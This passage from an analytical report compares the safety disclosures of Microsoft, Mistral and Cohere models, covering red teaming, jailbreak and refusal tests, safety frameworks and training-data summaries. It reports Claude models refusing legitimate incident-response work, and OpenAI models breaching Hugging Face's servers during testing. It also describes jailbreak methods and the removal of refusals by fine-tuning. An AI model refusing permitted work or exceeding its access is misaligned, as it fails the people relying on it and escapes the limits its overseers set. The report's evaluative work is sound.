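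The zeros are hard to interpret because the model may have refused the tasks rather than failed them, as may also have happened in Amazon's hacking tests of Nova Premier. Microsoft AI ran the benchmarks on the release version, which it had trained not to carry out offensive tasks and calibrated to be cautious with ambiguous requests. A deeper assessment under Microsoft's framework is supposed to avoid this problem by using fine-tuning or other methods to bring out a model's full ability.

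The card describes a four-part assessment. First, the AI Red Team benchmarked the model on writing malware, finding flaws in critical infrastructure, developing complete exploits and carrying out long tasks, all on a network cut off from the internet. Next, an automated system attacked the model's safeguards using more than a million multi-turn jailbreak conversations. Microsoft's security experts then manually probed for dangerous abilities and tested the model in realistic workflows to see whether several harmless-looking outputs could be combined into an attack. Finally, an outside organization assessed the model separately.

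This is a serious program, but Microsoft AI reports almost none of its results. The card doesn't give an attack success rate for the million conversations or describe what the experts got the model to do. It also doesn't name the outside assessor or describe what access the assessor had. The only outcome it discloses is that there were "no critical-severity findings", which does not rule out serious findings one level below. Microsoft AI also trained the model to forget material that could help with weapons and other harms unrelated to cyber defense, but reports no test of whether the training worked.

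The card also doesn't give a risk level, although parts of it closely resemble the framework. For example, Microsoft AI calls its first set of benchmarks "leading indicators" of cyber capability. Under the framework, a model could rate high for cyberattacks if it gave less-skilled attackers meaningful help, such as by discovering previously unknown flaws. This model was built to discover flaws, so customers might reasonably want to know how close it comes to a high rating. The restrictions on access reduce the risk considerably, but the framework has Microsoft rate a model both before and after accounting for safeguards, so restricted access is no reason to skip the rating.

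Microsoft may again have thought the framework didn't apply. The model has only 5 billion active parameters, and the fine-tuning may have used less than a third of the original compute. The card doesn't give the compute figure readers would need to check this.

Microsoft AI's *Data Summary for MAI-Cyber-1-Flash* (2026) states that the model was built on the programming model, which was in turn built on MAI-Thinking-1. Microsoft published no dangerous-capability results for MAI-Thinking-1, and this gap matters more because the company has built specialized products on that model.

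### The successor that Microsoft compares with GPT-6 Astra

Microsoft announced seven more MAI models on 17 November 2026. Microsoft AI's *Seven new world class models at scalable price-performance* (2026) presents them mainly as cheaper alternatives to the leading labs' models. Microsoft says that MAI Code 2, for instance, reaches 98% of the coding quality of OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol at about 40% of the price.

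Microsoft's boldest claim is that MAI Cyber 2 Flash beats GPT-6 Astra on a test called CyberGym-E2E for less than 2% of the cost per task. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026), a summary on a software directory, gives the scores as 92.3% and 91.5%. Microsoft left out 92 of the 905 tasks because they overlapped with its training data, and it was right to exclude them and to disclose that it had. On the remaining 813 tasks, the difference comes to about seven tasks, which could easily be chance. GPT-6 Astra also had half the reasoning budget, according to TrustList. It would be safer to say that Microsoft's model matches GPT-6 Astra on this test.

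Even a tie would be striking, because OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity. One benchmark of finding flaws doesn't put MAI Cyber 2 Flash in that category, which also requires the ability to exploit them. But TrustList also reports a score of 40.4% on WebExploitBench, slightly ahead of another company's security model. These results make it harder to argue that Microsoft's cyber models are too weak to need a threshold finding.

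A search found no model card for MAI Cyber 2 Flash. Microsoft still has time to publish one, because customers won't get the model until mid-December, when it becomes available inside Microsoft's security products. If the new card follows the July one, it will include benchmark scores and a description of the red teaming. The most important addition would be a rating on the framework's scale.

### The eight questions for the MAI models

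The answers for MAI-Thinking-1 come from both its card and its technical report. "None found" for MAI Cyber 2 Flash applies to the period before customers have access.

| Question | MAI-Thinking-1 | MAI-Cyber-1-Flash | MAI Cyber 2 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out by release day? | Apparently. The card refers readers to the technical report | Apparently. The data summary carries the release date | Not yet due. No card found |
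| Training data and compute? | Mostly. Types of data, tokens and chips, enough for an estimate of compute | Partly. A data summary, but no compute figure in the card | None found |
| Dangerous-capability numbers? | No. "Out of scope for this release" | Yes for cyberattacks, none for other risks | Partly. Cyber benchmark scores from the launch |
| Threshold finding? | No | No | None found |
| Safeguards tested? | Yes. Attack success rates for three types of jailbreak | Partly. Extensive tests, but no success rates | None found |
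| Model's own conduct? | No. Factual honesty only | No results on deception or awareness of being tested | None found |
| Outside testers and access? | Partly. Unnamed contractors | Partly. One unnamed assessor, with no details of access | None found |
| Failures reported? | Yes. Weaknesses in six languages and against one automated attack | Partly. Low benchmark scores and a warning that it may refuse legitimate work | None found |

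## What does Mistral publish with its models?

Mistral has built its reputation on openness. It released the weights of its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023, a few months after its founding, and has since done the same for many others. Anyone can therefore examine these models in ways that Anthropic and OpenAI don't allow for Claude or GPT-6. Mistral is much less open in its written documentation, which mostly covers performance.

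### The documents that come with a release

Mistral usually publishes a documentation page and a launch post for each model, along with a model card on Hugging Face if the weights are open. Some models also have a research paper. Mistral's legal site has a separate "AI governance" area for documents related to European law.

Mistral's documentation pages are closer to product listings than to model cards. The page for Large 4, its newest flagship, has a one-sentence description, icons that rate speed and performance, the price, the maximum input length and a list of features. The page for Medium 3.5, a model from April 2026, seems similar. ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes to companies' terms, classifies that page as a model card, but its summary of the page covers only the price, input length, license and features.

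The Hugging Face card for Large 3, released on 2 December 2025, is longer. Mistral recommends the model for tasks such as coding and understanding long documents, gives advice on settings, and includes a lot of sample code. The card lists three limitations: specialized reasoning models can do better on strict reasoning, models designed for images can do better on images, and the model's size makes it hard to run. All three would help a customer choose a model, but none concerns safety. The only misuse Mistral prohibits in the card is violating other people's rights, such as intellectual property rights. Mistral had agreed in Seoul to report "domains of appropriate and inappropriate use", and this card covers appropriate use much better than inappropriate use.

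The table compares the documentation found for the three models. The entries for Medium 3.5 rely on ConductAtlas's summary, so a fuller card may fill some of the gaps.

| | Large 3 (December 2025) | Medium 3.5 (April 2026) | Large 4 (October 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Nothing in the card. A separate summary exists | None found | More than 160 languages |
| Compute | About 3,000 Nvidia H200 chips, but not for how long | None found | 3,800 Nvidia Grace Blackwell chips for about two months |
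| Safety tests | None in the card | None found | Refusal rate for malicious cyber requests, and red teaming by partners |
| Limits | Three, on performance and deployment | None found | Some benchmarks on which rivals did better |
| License | Apache 2.0, a standard open-source license | Modified MIT | A custom Mistral license, according to plans before release |

Mistral has deprecated the two older models and named Large 4 as the replacement for Large 3 (Mistral, 2025). But people who downloaded the weights can keep using them, so the documentation is still relevant after Mistral stops recommending a model.

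### Technical detail on Magistral and Ministral 3

Mistral can be very informative about training methods. In June 2025 it published a paper on Magistral, its first reasoning model, which it trained by reinforcement learning instead of having it imitate another model's reasoning. Magistral attempted each mathematics or coding problem several times, and the team rewarded answers that were correct, properly formatted, not too long and in the user's language.

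The team began with about 700,000 mathematics problems and kept 38,000 after removing those whose answers software couldn't check reliably and those that were too easy or too hard. On a 2024 American mathematics contest, the larger version of Magistral scored 73.6%, compared with 26.8% for the model it started from. The team also described ideas that failed, such as giving partial credit for programs that passed only some of their tests.

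Mistral's paper on Ministral 3, a family of small models released alongside Large 3, describes a technique called cascade distillation. The team removed the parts of a larger model, Mistral Small 3.1, that contributed least, then trained what was left to imitate the original. It repeated this process to make progressively smaller models, with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters.

Like Microsoft's papers on Phi, these papers are useful to other researchers. They show that Mistral can write detailed technical reports and is willing to publish its work, including some of its failures. But a customer couldn't learn from them whether a model could help someone make a weapon.

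### Training data

In its help center, Mistral writes, "We do not disclose the datasets used to train our models," and explains that this protects its intellectual property and helps maintain model quality. Stanford CRFM's *Mistral Transparency Report* quotes an older version, in which Mistral wrote that it did not "communicate on" its datasets, and gives Mistral Medium 3 no credit for disclosure about data.

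The first reason makes sense, since a rival could learn a lot from a list of datasets. The second is harder to follow, because publishing a list wouldn't change a model Mistral had already trained.

Mistral publishes some information about its training data because European law now requires a public summary. Its *Public Summary of Training Content* for the 8-billion-parameter Ministral 3 reports more than 10 trillion tokens of text data and says data collection ended in July 2025. Mistral used web pages, data from outside suppliers, text generated by its own and other models, and data from users of its other products who had not opted out. It names only one public dataset, Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. Mistral wrote "NA" in the field for the names of its web crawlers, although Anthropic names its crawler.

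The summary is dated 31 July 2025, which can't be right because it gives the model's release date as 2 December 2025. AIAL's *Ministral 3 3B* (2026), a review by the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin, dates the almost identical summary for the smallest model to 31 July 2026. If that is also the correct date for this summary, Mistral finished it eight months after release and two days before the EU began enforcing the requirement. That would fit Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* (2025), an opinion piece from the time of the December launch, which complained that no meaningful data summary was available for the Mistral 3 models.

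AIAL also criticized Mistral for leaving out a list of the websites it had crawled and a full list of its large public datasets. AIAL's wider survey, *GPAI Training Transparency*, includes summaries for Large 3, Small 4 and the Ministral 3 models. AIAL couldn't find summaries for Devstral 2 or Devstral Small, two programming models that it thinks need them.

### Large 4 and cybersecurity

Mistral opened a public preview of Large 4, a trillion-parameter model, on its own servers on 6 October 2026. Before releasing the weights, it had cybersecurity leaders, selected partners and state authorities red-team the model with reduced moderation and expanded cyber capabilities. It released the weights on 29 October, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Mistral says its new model, Large 4, is the best open model*.

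This order is sensible for an open-weight release, because Mistral could still have changed or withdrawn the preview if the testers had found something serious. Reducing the moderation was also sensible, and METR had advised Amazon to do the same when repeating some of its tests of Nova Premier.

However, the model changed during the testing period. Mistral continued its reinforcement learning for three more weeks, and the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding agents, rose from 28% to 41%. A red-team result from early October is weak evidence about abilities that the model gained later that month. Mistral may have given the testers newer versions, as OpenAI did with SecureBio, but outsiders can't know unless it publishes the dates and versions.

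#### Abilities that Mistral advertises

Mistral promotes some abilities that other companies test for as dangers. Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite solved four of the 40 puzzles in Cybench without guidance, and Amazon used this poor performance as evidence that the model was below the threshold for cyberattacks. Mistral couldn't make that argument for Large 4, because the preview solved 93% of the puzzles, or about 37.

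The preview also scored 82% on a test of reproducing a real flaw in open-source software and then repairing it. Mistral reports that this was the highest score of any model, and that Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral argues that defenders often need to prove a flaw is real before they can fix it, which is true, but attackers also need to prove this before they can exploit it.

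Large 4 might not cross a threshold like Amazon's despite these scores, because reproducing a known flaw is easier than discovering a valuable new one, and Cybench puzzles are simpler than real networks. But the scores are too high for Mistral to treat the answer as obvious, and customers and governments would learn much more from a finding on whether the model crosses such a threshold than from another benchmark.

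Mistral's performance claims also need some care. Its vice president of science, Pierre Stock, told Nolan that Large 4 was the best open-weight model for cybersecurity. Large 4 scores 51% in Mistral's own chart of the Artificial Analysis Cyber Index, which tests whether a model can find, reproduce and repair flaws. Two Chinese models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, score higher, at 56% and 57%.

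#### A refusal rate of 96.6%

When it released the weights, Mistral reported that Large 4 refused 96.6% of malicious cyber requests, up from about 95% for the preview. The figure was 94% for Kimi K3, 87% for GLM-5.3, 84% for Google's Gemma-4-31B and 51% for DeepSeek-V4-Pro. This is more safety evidence than Mistral published in the card for Large 3.

The requests came from three public test sets, JailbreakBench, StrongREJECT and AgentHarm, so developers can train on similar prompts. The number of cyber requests may also be small, since JailbreakBench has only ten on malware and hacking. Most importantly, the requests are recognizably malicious. A competent attacker would pretend to be a defender testing a company's own systems, and Mistral wants the model to accept requests from such defenders. A better test would have attackers disguise their purpose and keep trying after a refusal. When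 Microsoft AI tried adaptive attacks on MAI-Thinking-1, more than a quarter succeeded.

As with Phi, users may be able to train away Large 4's refusals, but Large 4 is far more capable, so removing them could do more harm. Mistral's 96.6% figure applies only to the model as released.

### Does Mistral have a safety framework?

Mistral still had no published safety framework in December 2025, according to METR, and a search found none published since then.

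Mistral might still have an unpublished document much like a system card. In its data summary, it confirms that it has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary code that companies can use to show that they comply with the AI Act. Under the Code's safety chapter, a company whose model poses "systemic risk" writes a safety framework and a report on the model's risks and safeguards, and sends both to the European Commission's AI Office. The company has to publish only summaries, and only if they are needed to assess or reduce the risks.

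Large 3 probably didn't need one. Mistral classifies it on its governance site as a "General Purpose AI Model", with no mention of systemic risk, and offers its documentation as a zip file. Large 3 has 41 billion active parameters, so by the rule of thumb used earlier for Phi-4, it would have reached the EU's systemic-risk threshold of 10^25 operations only after about 41 trillion training tokens. Microsoft trained MAI-Thinking-1 on about 34 trillion, so Mistral's classification is plausible, but Large 3's card doesn't give the token count needed to check it.

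A rough estimate suggests that Large 4 is near the EU's threshold and quite possibly over it. Franzen (2026) reported in *Mistral debuts Large 4 'Le Chonk', a 1-trillion parameter text output model* that training took roughly two months. Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips can each do about 2.5 × 10^15 operations per second at a precision commonly used for training. If 3,800 of them ran for 60 days at a fifth of that speed, which would be fairly low for a large training run, they would do about 10^25 operations in total.

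If the model is over the threshold, Mistral should have a framework and a model report on file with the AI Office, unless it has persuaded the office that the model doesn't pose systemic risk. Regulators could assess these documents, but filing them wouldn't fulfil Mistral's Seoul commitment to publish its framework.

### Can open weights replace a safety report?

Mistral has given several reasons for releasing weights. Some of them could also be reasons to publish less about safety, though a search found no statement in which Mistral explicitly makes that argument.

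Open weights provide some transparency. Mistral promised customers "the transparency and control of open-source models" when it launched the Mistral 3 family. Researchers can run any test they like on a downloaded model without asking Mistral, and can train away its refusals to test what information it can provide. By contrast, SecureBio could test GPT-6.2 Astra without safeguards only because OpenAI gave it special access.

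But weights are an enormous set of numbers, and nobody can read a model's training data or its developer's test results from them. Liesenfeld (2025), writing for the European Open Source AI Index, accused Mistral of "open-washing" because it had released weights while keeping the training data secret. He argued that without documented data, it is "impossible" for outsiders to properly evaluate a model's performance or test whether it complies with the rules. That is too strong, since researchers can learn a lot by testing a model directly, though they can't easily tell whether the test questions were in its training data.

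Stock made a similar point about Mistral's competitors when he questioned whether companies could trust Chinese open models and suggested that someone could alter a model to leak a company's secrets. Those models have open weights too, so his concern implies that having the weights isn't enough to establish what a model will do. Mistral describes Large 4 as having a "clear lineage from inception to release", but customers mostly can't verify this because Mistral doesn't disclose the datasets.

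Outside testing also comes too late to inform the decision to release the weights, and it can be expensive. Large 3 needs a server with several high-end chips, and Large 4 is about 50% larger. Few academic groups could afford to fine-tune a model of that size and test it thoroughly.

Outside tests can still reveal problems that the developer hasn't disclosed. According to Euronews' *Mistral AI models '60 times more prone' to generate child sexual exploitation* (2025), Enkrypt AI, which sells safety tests, found Mistral's Pixtral Large 60 times more likely than GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet to produce child sexual exploitation material. Mistral replied that it had a zero-tolerance policy and was partnering with the nonprofit Thorn on red teaming. Thorn told Euronews that it was in discussions with Mistral but wasn't working with it on red teaming. Enkrypt AI used hosted versions, so its test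 didn't depend on open weights.

#### Leaving safety to the customer

Mistral's other main argument is that customers should be able to set their own rules. In the preview post for Large 4, Mistral said that open weights let organizations do advanced security work "under their own policies", without a provider's refusals. Nolan describes a case that supports this. After OpenAI models breached Hugging Face's servers during testing in July 2026, Hugging Face's staff tried to use Claude models in their response, but the Claude models refused much of the work, and the team switched to a Chinese open model.

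In August 2026 Mistral also released Shieldstral, an open-weight classifier that customers can use to check text and images for unsafe content. A bank that runs Large 4 on its own servers could add Shieldstral and adjust it to its needs, and the bank would know more than Mistral about what its staff should be allowed to do.

To do this well, the bank needs to know which attacks get past the model's refusals, whether the model obeys instructions hidden in documents, and how often it exceeds its permissions. Mistral is in the best position to test for these once and share the results with every customer. Otherwise each customer has to repeat the tests or go without them. Relying on customers to install Shieldstral also offers no protection against a customer who wants to do harm, because that customer won't install it.

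Stock also argues that open weights protect customers from losing access, as Anthropic's customers did in June 2026, when a US export-control directive forced the company to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for nearly three weeks. This is a good reason to release weights, but Mistral could release the same weights with a safety report. OpenAI published one with its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible in biology and cybersecurity, tested it, and concluded that this version did not reach the High level in OpenAI's framework.

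### The eight questions for Mistral Large 4

Documentation listed as "none found" here may still exist. Mistral promised in October to share more about how it trained Large 4, and it may have given unpublished documents to the AI Office. A search also didn't find the model's card on Hugging Face, where Mistral posted the weights.

| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Out by release day? | Partly | Mistral published a launch post with the public preview on 6 October, while red teaming was still under way. The 96.6% refusal rate came with the weights |
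| Training data and compute? | Partly | Number of languages, chips and approximate training time, enough for a rough estimate of compute. Mistral's policy is not to disclose datasets |
| Dangerous-capability numbers? | Yes for cybersecurity, none found for weapons or AI research | 93% on Cybench and 82% on reproducing and repairing a real flaw, both presented as selling points |
| Threshold finding? | None found | No published safety framework found that would define a threshold |
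| Safeguards tested? | Partly | Refusal rates on three public test sets, with four rival models for comparison. No results found for adaptive attacks or for versions with refusals trained away |
| Model's own conduct? | None found | No results found on deception or awareness of being tested |
| Outside testers and access? | Partly | Mistral described its red-teamers by type and disclosed that they had reduced moderation. It named the consultancy Booz Allen, whose published comments are about how well the model finds flaws and at what cost |
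| Failures reported? | None found for safety | Mistral's charts show some rivals ahead on performance |

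## What does Cohere publish with its Command models?

Unlike Mistral, Cohere published a safety framework in time for the Paris summit. Cohere sells its Command models mainly to businesses and governments, many of which run them on their own computers, where Cohere can't see their prompts. It wrote the framework with these customers in mind, and the result differs greatly from Amazon's and Microsoft's frameworks.

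### Which risks does the framework cover?

In the Secure AI Frontier Model Framework, Cohere separates malicious use of a model from harm that arises in ordinary use. It then rates four examples by how likely and how severe the harm would be in a business setting:

| Harm | Example | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarizing résumés for hiring managers | High | High |
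| Insecure code | Writing software for a company that holds private data | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Malware | Writing code for a cybercrime | Low | High to very high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Writing stories with an AI writing assistant | Low | Very high |

Both "low" ratings rest on the assumption that employers control what their staff do with company software. Cohere adds that the same model in a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile.

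Cohere describes how other companies set thresholds for catastrophic risks such as weapons and self-replication, but doesn't set any itself. It argues that the research is immature. It says studies of biological risk look at access to information but ignore the other steps in making a weapon, and don't systematically compare language models with the internet. Cohere therefore concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today". When it announced the framework, it dismissed the others as "speculative risks".

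The criticism of the research was somewhat persuasive in February 2025, but it is a better argument for improving the tests than for skipping them. More evidence is also available now, including the radiological uplift that Nemesys found in Amazon's Nova 2.0 Lite. Cohere promised to update the framework, but in December 2026 its website still presented the February 2025 text as the first published version.

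Cohere considers a model ready for release if tests show "no significant regressions" compared with the models it has already launched. It calls this standard a "bright line" and uses it instead of a capability threshold. The chief scientist makes the final decision.

Cohere can use this rule to catch a model that has become worse at refusing, but not one that has become more dangerous by becoming more capable, because better knowledge of virology would count as an improvement. The rule also lacks the limit on acceptable risk called for in clause II of the Seoul commitments. These gaps help explain why *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave Cohere the lowest score of twelve companies.

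### How Cohere trained Command A

Cohere describes its safety work on a model most fully in its technical report, *Command A* (2025), which covers a model with 111 billion parameters and a smaller one, Command R7B. Cohere trained six specialist versions of the model, one for safety and the others for areas such as code and mathematics, and combined them by averaging their parameters.

To make the model safer, Cohere first removed websites known for sexual content or child abuse material from the training data. It then trained the safety specialist on harmful requests that the model should refuse and on requests it should answer, including harmless ones that resembled harmful ones in wording and structure. Training the model to imitate good answers was the more efficient way to make it safer, while training it on pairs of better and worse answers was crucial for preventing needless refusals.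 The biggest improvement came from a final "polishing" stage, in which Cohere trained the combined model on human preferences.

Cohere concentrated on five categories of harm: violence and hate, misinformation, self-harm, child sexual exploitation, and sexual content. Weapons and cyberattacks are not among them.

### The strict and contextual modes

Customers can adjust some of the model's refusals by choosing a safety mode. Each mode is a written instruction added to the model's prompt, and Cohere's *Safety Modes* gives the wording. In strict mode, the model should refuse anything involving violence, hate, misinformation or sex, avoid profanity, and give no instructions for illegal or regulated activities. In contextual mode, the default, it may discuss sensitive subjects but should not provide anything that could lead to harm. If a user asks for a gory account of how people died of the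 plague, the model declines in strict mode and answers in contextual mode. Both modes keep the protections against core harms, such as content that endangers children.

The modes are sensible because a newspaper and a bank need different rules. But strict mode is unavailable when a customer connects the model to tools or documents, which is where many businesses would want it. Cohere's system then uses contextual mode, even if the customer selected strict. In the framework, Cohere suggested strict mode for a company that offers the model to a large workforce. Such a company couldn't use it for an assistant that searches company files, which is one of the main uses Cohere advertises.

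### How Command A did in Cohere's tests

Cohere tested Command A with and without the modes. The tests without them are more relevant to open weights, because people who download a model write their own prompts. Cohere gave each model prompts meant to draw out harmful content, and another AI model judged the answers. The table shows the percentage of safe responses for Command A, its predecessor and four rivals. The last column is a plain average of the five categories, calculated for this report from Cohere's figures.

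| Model | Misinfor-mation | Self-harm | Child sexual exploitation | Sexual content | Violence and hate | Cohere's overall score | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Command A | 67.9 | 61.2 | 87.5 | 63.1 | 89.7 | 70.4 | 73.9 |
| Command R+ (previous model) | 42.3 | 21.9 | 45.9 | 5.1 | 47.3 | 30.2 | 32.5 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 76.9 | 90.4 | 98.5 | 94.4 | 93.1 | 80.0 | 90.7 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 61.5 | 60.3 | 86.3 | 91.6 | 90.0 | 71.4 | 77.9 |
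| GPT-4o | 76.9 | 69.9 | 33.7 | 95.5 | 84.4 | 65.6 | 72.1 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 57.7 | 37.0 | 74.8 | 8.0 | 71.0 | 45.7 | 49.7 |

Command A was a big improvement on Command R+, but it still gave unsafe answers to more than a third of prompts about self-harm and one in eight about child sexual exploitation. Cohere deserves credit for publishing these unflattering results.

Cohere says that it weighted the categories equally in the overall scores, but the scores match a plain average only for the smaller models in its report, not for the large ones. Either the table contains a mistake or the scores include something Cohere didn't list. Command A comes third under both the published scores and a plain average, but a plain average widens its gap to Claude from about 10 points to about 17, so Cohere's description of it as "closely following" Claude is generous.

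The scores also show that the bright line is a weak requirement. Command R+ gave safe answers less than a third of the time in this test. A successor that gave safe answers 35% of the time would not have been a regression, so this result would not have delayed its release.

Cohere also reports that Command A "significantly outperforms all competitors" in relative safety. In this test, a panel of AI judges compared two models' answers to the same prompt and chose the safer one, or the better-quality one if both were equally safe. A safe refusal can therefore lose to a safe explanation, and Cohere acknowledges that this is why Command A beat Claude despite giving more unsafe answers. The result is useful to customers who dislike unhelpful refusals, but it only partly measures safety.

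Command A refused 1.1% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, the public test that Microsoft used for Phi-3. It refused 7.1% on Cohere's own, harder set, level with GPT-4o and more than the other large models. Cohere built that set by looking for weaknesses in Command R+, so the set may be harder for Cohere's models than for others.

Cohere tested Command A for discrimination in hiring, the top-rated risk in its framework. It changed the race or gender of job applicants in résumés and checked whether the model's summaries changed in a meaningful way. Command A passed every test for gender and failed 1% of those for race, about the same as Llama 3.3 and Mistral Large 2. Cohere gave less attention to insecure code, which the framework also rates as fairly likely. The ten or so coding benchmarks it names measure whether code works, not whether it is secure.

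Command A's safety results don't cover weapons, cyberattacks or AI research, the usual domains for dangerous-capability testing. They also don't include a jailbreak success rate or the name of any outside tester.

### Did the documents grow or shrink?

Cohere's safety documentation grew from 2024 to early 2025 and then shrank. The *Command R and Command R+ Model Card* (2024) describes intended and unintended uses and reports results on BOLD, a bias test with nearly 24,000 prompts. In its framework, Cohere used BOLD as an example of a test that it runs on new models and publishes results for. But the Command A report doesn't list BOLD among its safety tests, and a search found no BOLD results for later Command models.

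Command A Reasoning followed in August 2025. The release note from Cohere (2025) covers the model's size, languages and tool use, and The Decoder's *Cohere unveils Command A Reasoning* lists benchmarks on which the model reportedly beat rivals. OSAI Index (2025), a European project that rates the openness of AI models, found no technical paper for the model and noted that its model card gave no information about training data or how Cohere had tuned it to follow instructions.

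Cohere does disclose one important weakness in its documentation, which warns that the safety modes are "not optimized" for Command A Reasoning when reasoning is switched on and tells customers to monitor the model closely in sensitive settings. Reasoning is the main feature this model adds to Command A. If the safety modes work less well with reasoning on, that looks like the sort of regression the bright line is supposed to prevent, unless Cohere tested the difference and found it insignificant. A search found no published comparison.

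#### Command A+

Cohere released Command A+ on 20 May 2026. It has 218 billion parameters, of which it uses 25 billion at a time, and it accepts images as well as text. Cohere calls it the last model in the Command A family, and a search found no newer Command model. *North Mini Code* describes an open-weight programming model that Cohere released in June under a name other than Command.

The documents for Command A+ mostly cover performance and installation. Cohere's *Introducing Command A+* (2026) reports that the model scored 25% on Terminal-Bench Hard, a test of coding agents, up from 3% for Command A Reasoning, and 85% on a test of customer service for a telecoms company, up from 37%. The post contains no safety results. The model card from Cohere Labs, the company's research arm, has long passages of sample code but no section on safety, limitations or intended uses.

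Cohere's documentation page is a little fuller. It lists suggested uses and gives standard details such as the architecture, hardware requirements, license and types of training data, but it has no safety results or list of limitations either. Cohere had promised in the framework to publish evaluation results and model limitations, and in Seoul it had agreed to report limitations and inappropriate uses. The 2024 card for Command R covered these subjects better than anything found for Command A+.

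Cohere published many pages of safety tests for Command A, but apparently none for a successor that is much better at carrying out tasks on its own. Cohere may well have run the same tests again, since the framework requires them before a launch, but customers can't see the results.

Cohere expanded only its information on training data. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Command A+* (2026) is dated 31 July, ten weeks after the model's release and just before EU enforcement began. Cohere says it used public web data, data from outside suppliers, and text generated by Command A and other models. It stopped using its own web crawler in August 2025, though its suppliers may use theirs.

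The summary is vague about the most important details. The only public dataset it names is Common Crawl, which is also the only one Mistral named for Ministral 3. In the field for the most relevant domain names, meaning the websites that supplied the most data, Cohere listed types of content, such as "educational, government, science and technology", instead of websites.

Cohere may not have told the EU much more about safety. Cohere (2026) confirms that it has signed the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, but Command A+ is probably below the systemic-risk threshold. By the rule of thumb used earlier for Phi-4, the model would have needed about 67 trillion training tokens to reach that threshold, twice as many as Microsoft used for MAI-Thinking-1.

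### What does the Apache 2.0 license change?

Cohere had also released the weights of earlier Command models, but with conditions. The license for Command A prohibits commercial use and comes with an acceptable-use addendum. Command A+ has the Apache 2.0 license, which lets anyone use, modify and sell the model for any purpose. This was a first for the company, according to VentureBeat's *Cohere cracks lossless quantization and native citations*. In a post quoted in BetaKit's *Cohere joins Silicon Valley heavyweights in call for open-source AI*, Cohere's co-founder Nick Frosst explained releasing open models by saying that the technology "needs to be controlled by the people who use it".

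Several of Cohere's safety measures depend on the customer having an account or contract with the company. On its own servers, Cohere can watch for abuse and close accounts. It explains to customers who run its models privately their responsibility for monitoring, and requires them by contract to follow its usage policy. But someone who downloads Command A+ needs no account or contract. They can leave out the safety-mode instruction, which is only text in the prompt, and may be able to train away the remaining refusals. Hugging Face counted about 86,000 downloads of one version of the model in a month.

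The change of license matters more for ordinary companies than for criminals, who could already download Command A and would have ignored its conditions. A business can now legally build a public chatbot on Command A+ without contacting Cohere, and may not know that it is responsible for adding safeguards. The model card would be the obvious place to explain this responsibility.

### Does risk depend on the deployment?

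Cohere documents different risks from the leading labs mainly because it believes a model causes harm only in combination with users, data and surroundings. An accountant using Command on a company network, with a manager, an employment contract and a limited set of files, is unlikely to ask for help with a weapon. But a slightly biased hiring tool could treat thousands of applicants unfairly without anyone intending it. Cohere concludes that it should focus on this kind of bias.

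Much of this is true. A test of virology knowledge won't detect bias in a hiring tool, and a bank choosing a model probably has more use for Cohere's résumé test than for a score on weapons questions. Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, has continued to resist the focus on catastrophe. *AI companies need to show their work* (Kervin, 2026) reports that he challenged doomsday predictions at a conference in September 2026.

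But the argument works only if Cohere knows where its models will run. It rated malware as unlikely because employers control their staff, and it acknowledged that the rating would change in another setting. Command A+ can run on any computer with the right chips. By Cohere's own reasoning, it should have done a new assessment for the release that assumed no employer, safety mode or monitoring. Cohere had already done part of this for Command A, when it tested the model without a safety mode to cover open-weight use.

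Cohere rated child sexual abuse material as unlikely in business settings but very severe, and tested for it anyway. This also undercuts the idea that it can leave out unlikely harms, and the same reasoning would justify at least a basic test on biological weapons. A developer can partly measure whether a particular model could help with a weapon, for example with WMDP, even if AI-assisted weapons are still speculative and abuse material is a proven problem. Test results would also strengthen a separate argument Cohere could make, that Command A+ is too far behind the leading models to be dangerous.

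In The Canadian Press' *Silicon Valley shouldn’t self-regulate on AI safety, Cohere CEO says* (2026), Gomez argues that a "small group of companies in Silicon Valley" shouldn't be left in charge of making AI safe. To share that job, governments and customers need evidence from developers everywhere, including Cohere.

### The eight questions for Command A+

The answers cover the launch post, model card, documentation page and training summary. A search found no technical report for Command A+.

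| Question | Answer | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Out by release day? | Partly | The launch post came out on the day, and the training summary ten weeks later. No safety evaluation found |
| Training data and compute? | Partly | Types of data and one named dataset, with no compute figure |
| Dangerous-capability numbers? | None found | No results on weapons, cyberattacks or AI research |
| Threshold finding? | None found | Cohere's framework sets no capability thresholds |
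| Safeguards tested? | None found | Cohere published safe-response rates for Command A, but none were found for this model |
| Model's own conduct? | None found | No results on deception or awareness of being tested |
| Outside testers and access? | None found | The framework mentions outside red-teamers in general terms |
| Failures reported? | None found | No limitations section in the model card or documentation page |

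## How do outside scorers rate the four companies' disclosure?

Several outside groups score AI companies on openness or safety, but a search found no ranking that includes all four of Amazon, Microsoft, Mistral and Cohere. The rankings also disagree. Amazon scored higher than OpenAI on one index but got about half of OpenAI's score on another.

*Report on foundation model impacts released* (Smith, 2026) describes one assessment that covers all four companies, along with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit, examined what 13 developers share about their models' effects after release, not the documents that come with a new model. It found that the public knows more than ever about how people use the models, but doesn't know how often the models cause harm.

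### Stanford's transparency index

The broadest measure of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, run from Stanford University. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators. Of these, 34 cover what went into the model, such as data, computing power, energy and money; 30 cover the model itself, including tests of its abilities and risks; and 36 cover its use and the company's policies. A search found no later edition.

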